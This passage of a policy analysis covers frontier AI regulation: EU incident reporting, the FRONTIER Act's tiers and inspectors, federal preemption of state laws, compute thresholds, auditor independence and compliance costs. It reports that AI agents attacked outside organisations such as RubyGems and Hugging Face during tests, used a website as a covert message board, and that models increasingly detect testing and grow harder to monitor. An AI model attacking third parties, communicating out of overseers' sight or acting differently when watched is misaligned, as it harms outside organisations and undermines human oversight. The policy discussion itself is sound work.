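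Companies' judgement about what to report soon became an issue. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI had not formally reported this to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It also hadn't reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act doesn't make clear how bad an incident must be to count as serious, so OpenAI may have read it narrowly without breaking it.

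In early October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations. Uuk said in November that the questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations may follow in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials are preparing them, though the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers. The companies could argue that the Act's exemption for research covers them, because both sets of attacks happened during tests. Officials could reply that failing to assess the dangers of internal research is itself a violation. The exemption also applies more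 clearly to a secret prototype than to a finished product, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack as unreleased. OpenAI might also argue that the attack took place in July, before the Commission had the power to fine the company.

California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 yet. Its suit against OpenAI over the attack relies mainly on older laws, which cover more cases than SB 53 because they don't require a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

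### What Congress is considering

No federal law requires frontier developers to have their models tested or audited. The White House Accord is voluntary, and so is the official review that President Trump created in June 2026. Members of Congress have proposed several compulsory schemes:

| Proposal | Main duties | Strongest power | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety frameworks for developers with over $500m in revenue | Penalties of up to $1m a day | Blocks laws on developing models for three years |
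| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, yearly audits, licensed inspectors for the largest developers | Suspending a model | Blocks new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty to design models to prevent catastrophes | Blocking a release | Overrides state AI laws |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first two. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about it and report incidents. Developers that also had more than $50m in revenue and spent at least $1bn on AI over the past three years must also have a framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5bn in revenue and $10bn in spending must also hire a licensed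 inspector, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation.

If the inspector finds an imminent danger of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and can renew the longer order only on fresh evidence. The developer can challenge the order, and the Secretary has to justify it. Defying it could cost $10m a day per violation. The summary lists any loss of control or theft of a model as a reportable incident, apparently without requiring an injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably count.

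The inspectors would apply an odd standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $30bn to society and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass, because the expected loss is $10bn. If a $100m safeguard would halve that risk, it would reduce the expected loss by $5bn, but the standard doesn't seem to require it, although the courts' negligence test would.

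Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the revision's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for dropping the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. The bill would let employees report an incident to the government but would not stop their employer from firing them for it. Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, so the terms may change.

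The Senate draft could go further, but its negotiators have not published a text. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading the talks and still disagree about who should test the models. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. A developer could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The judge would then have to weigh evidence about a disaster that hasn't happened, probably including classified material about weapons.

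### One national rule or many state rules?

Preemption of state laws has been the hardest part of these negotiations. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

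Only Congress could settle the matter. It has passed nothing, but its proposals have moved towards narrower preemption. The June draft would have displaced every state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that this included a California law on disclosing training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would leave such laws in place unless they dealt with catastrophic risk. It would also preserve laws that protect children or regulate how businesses use AI, but it would still displace the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

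Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Broad preemption may then be harder to pass, although two Democrats, Trahan and Klobuchar, have both worked on proposals that include some form of it.

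Supporters of a national rule can argue that California has, in theory, too little reason to be strict, because an attack with a biological weapon would not stop at the state's border. About one American in nine lives in California, so if a disaster harmed all Americans equally, Californians would bear only about a ninth of the loss, while their state gets a large share of the AI industry's jobs and taxes. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the expertise and resources for questions of national security, and that the federal government would take the lead in a crisis. Developers would also prefer one form and one deadline to several.

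California, New York and Illinois, which has a similar law, all define a critical safety incident the same way, which weakens that last point. The duplication mostly consists of developers sending similar reports to different offices at different times.

Opponents of preemption stress that the states acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces. A weak federal law with broad preemption would be worse for safety than no federal law, because states couldn't correct it after the first accident.

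Congress could also set minimum requirements and let states add to them. This would cause duplication, but New York's new office can limit it by accepting compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of some of the state's own reporting requirements.

### Do computing thresholds pick the right models?

A threshold based on computing power can miss a dangerous model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model on many tests of reasoning. Outside estimates suggest that training R1's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

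The problem gets worse as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

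A threshold based on abilities would be closer to what regulators care about, but they would have to test every model to learn which ones to supervise. Computing power is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. It is a reasonable first filter if officials can also add models it misses, as the Commission can under the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds, but its summary mentions no power to lower them.

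Revenue thresholds also leave a gap. A well-funded start-up could spend $3bn training models only for its own research and, because it had no revenue, avoid the main duties in California, in New York and under the FRONTIER Act, even though it could still lose control of an agent.

### Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay them?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose and pay their own inspectors. An inspector who is too strict may lose the contract, and the income would be hard to replace because only a handful of companies are that large. The bill would require inspectors to be licensed and would have Congress's auditors report each year on the inspectors' independence, but developers would still pay the inspectors.

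Who picks and pays an auditor matters a great deal, judging from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that were required to have their pollution audited and normally picked and paid their own auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The government could assign and pay AI inspectors in the same way, using fees from developers.

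AI models are harder to audit than chimney emissions. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Even honest auditors can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Few people outside the leading companies have the skills for this work, and those who do may hope to be hired by the companies they inspect.

Officials also need some ability to check the auditors. The signatories of an open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarises, complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

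Badly designed audits can discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a developer must report only the dangers its risk assessments reveal, it has a reason to assess less. A law can prevent this by setting a minimum amount of testing.

### Does supervision favour large companies and slow useful products?

Paperwork costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a big one, so rules can protect established companies from new competitors. The existing laws limit this effect by exempting most companies. There is little evidence on what the laws cost the companies they cover. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had chatbots read an early version of the RAISE Act and estimate the work it would involve. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000,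 or about 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500m revenue threshold.

A chatbot's guess about an early draft is weak evidence, but the true cost is unlikely to be a serious burden for such companies. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, mostly without a law requiring it. Audits and continuous inspection would cost more, and there seem to be no public cost figures for them or for the EU's code.

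Delay does more harm than paperwork. After the United States tightened its approval rules for medicines in 1962, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the rules for most of the drop. Later researchers attributed part of the decline to other causes. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug rarely know it, so regulators hear much more about the dangerous products they approve than about the useful ones they delay.

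Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, a licence takes two months, and each month of delay to a model costs the public $50m in lost benefits. Licensing every model would cost $2bn a year. To justify that cost, licensing would have to cut the yearly chance of the $100bn disaster by two percentage points, which is impossible if the chance is only 1%. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. A cut of 0.2 points would also be enough for the $100bn disaster if officials delayed only the two most worrying models each year.

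An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act delays even fewer models, since officials use it only when they find an imminent danger. But officials may act too late to stop an open-weight model, whose release can't be reversed. Approval before release is therefore much easier to justify for a few very capable open-weight models than for a chatbot that its developer can switch off.
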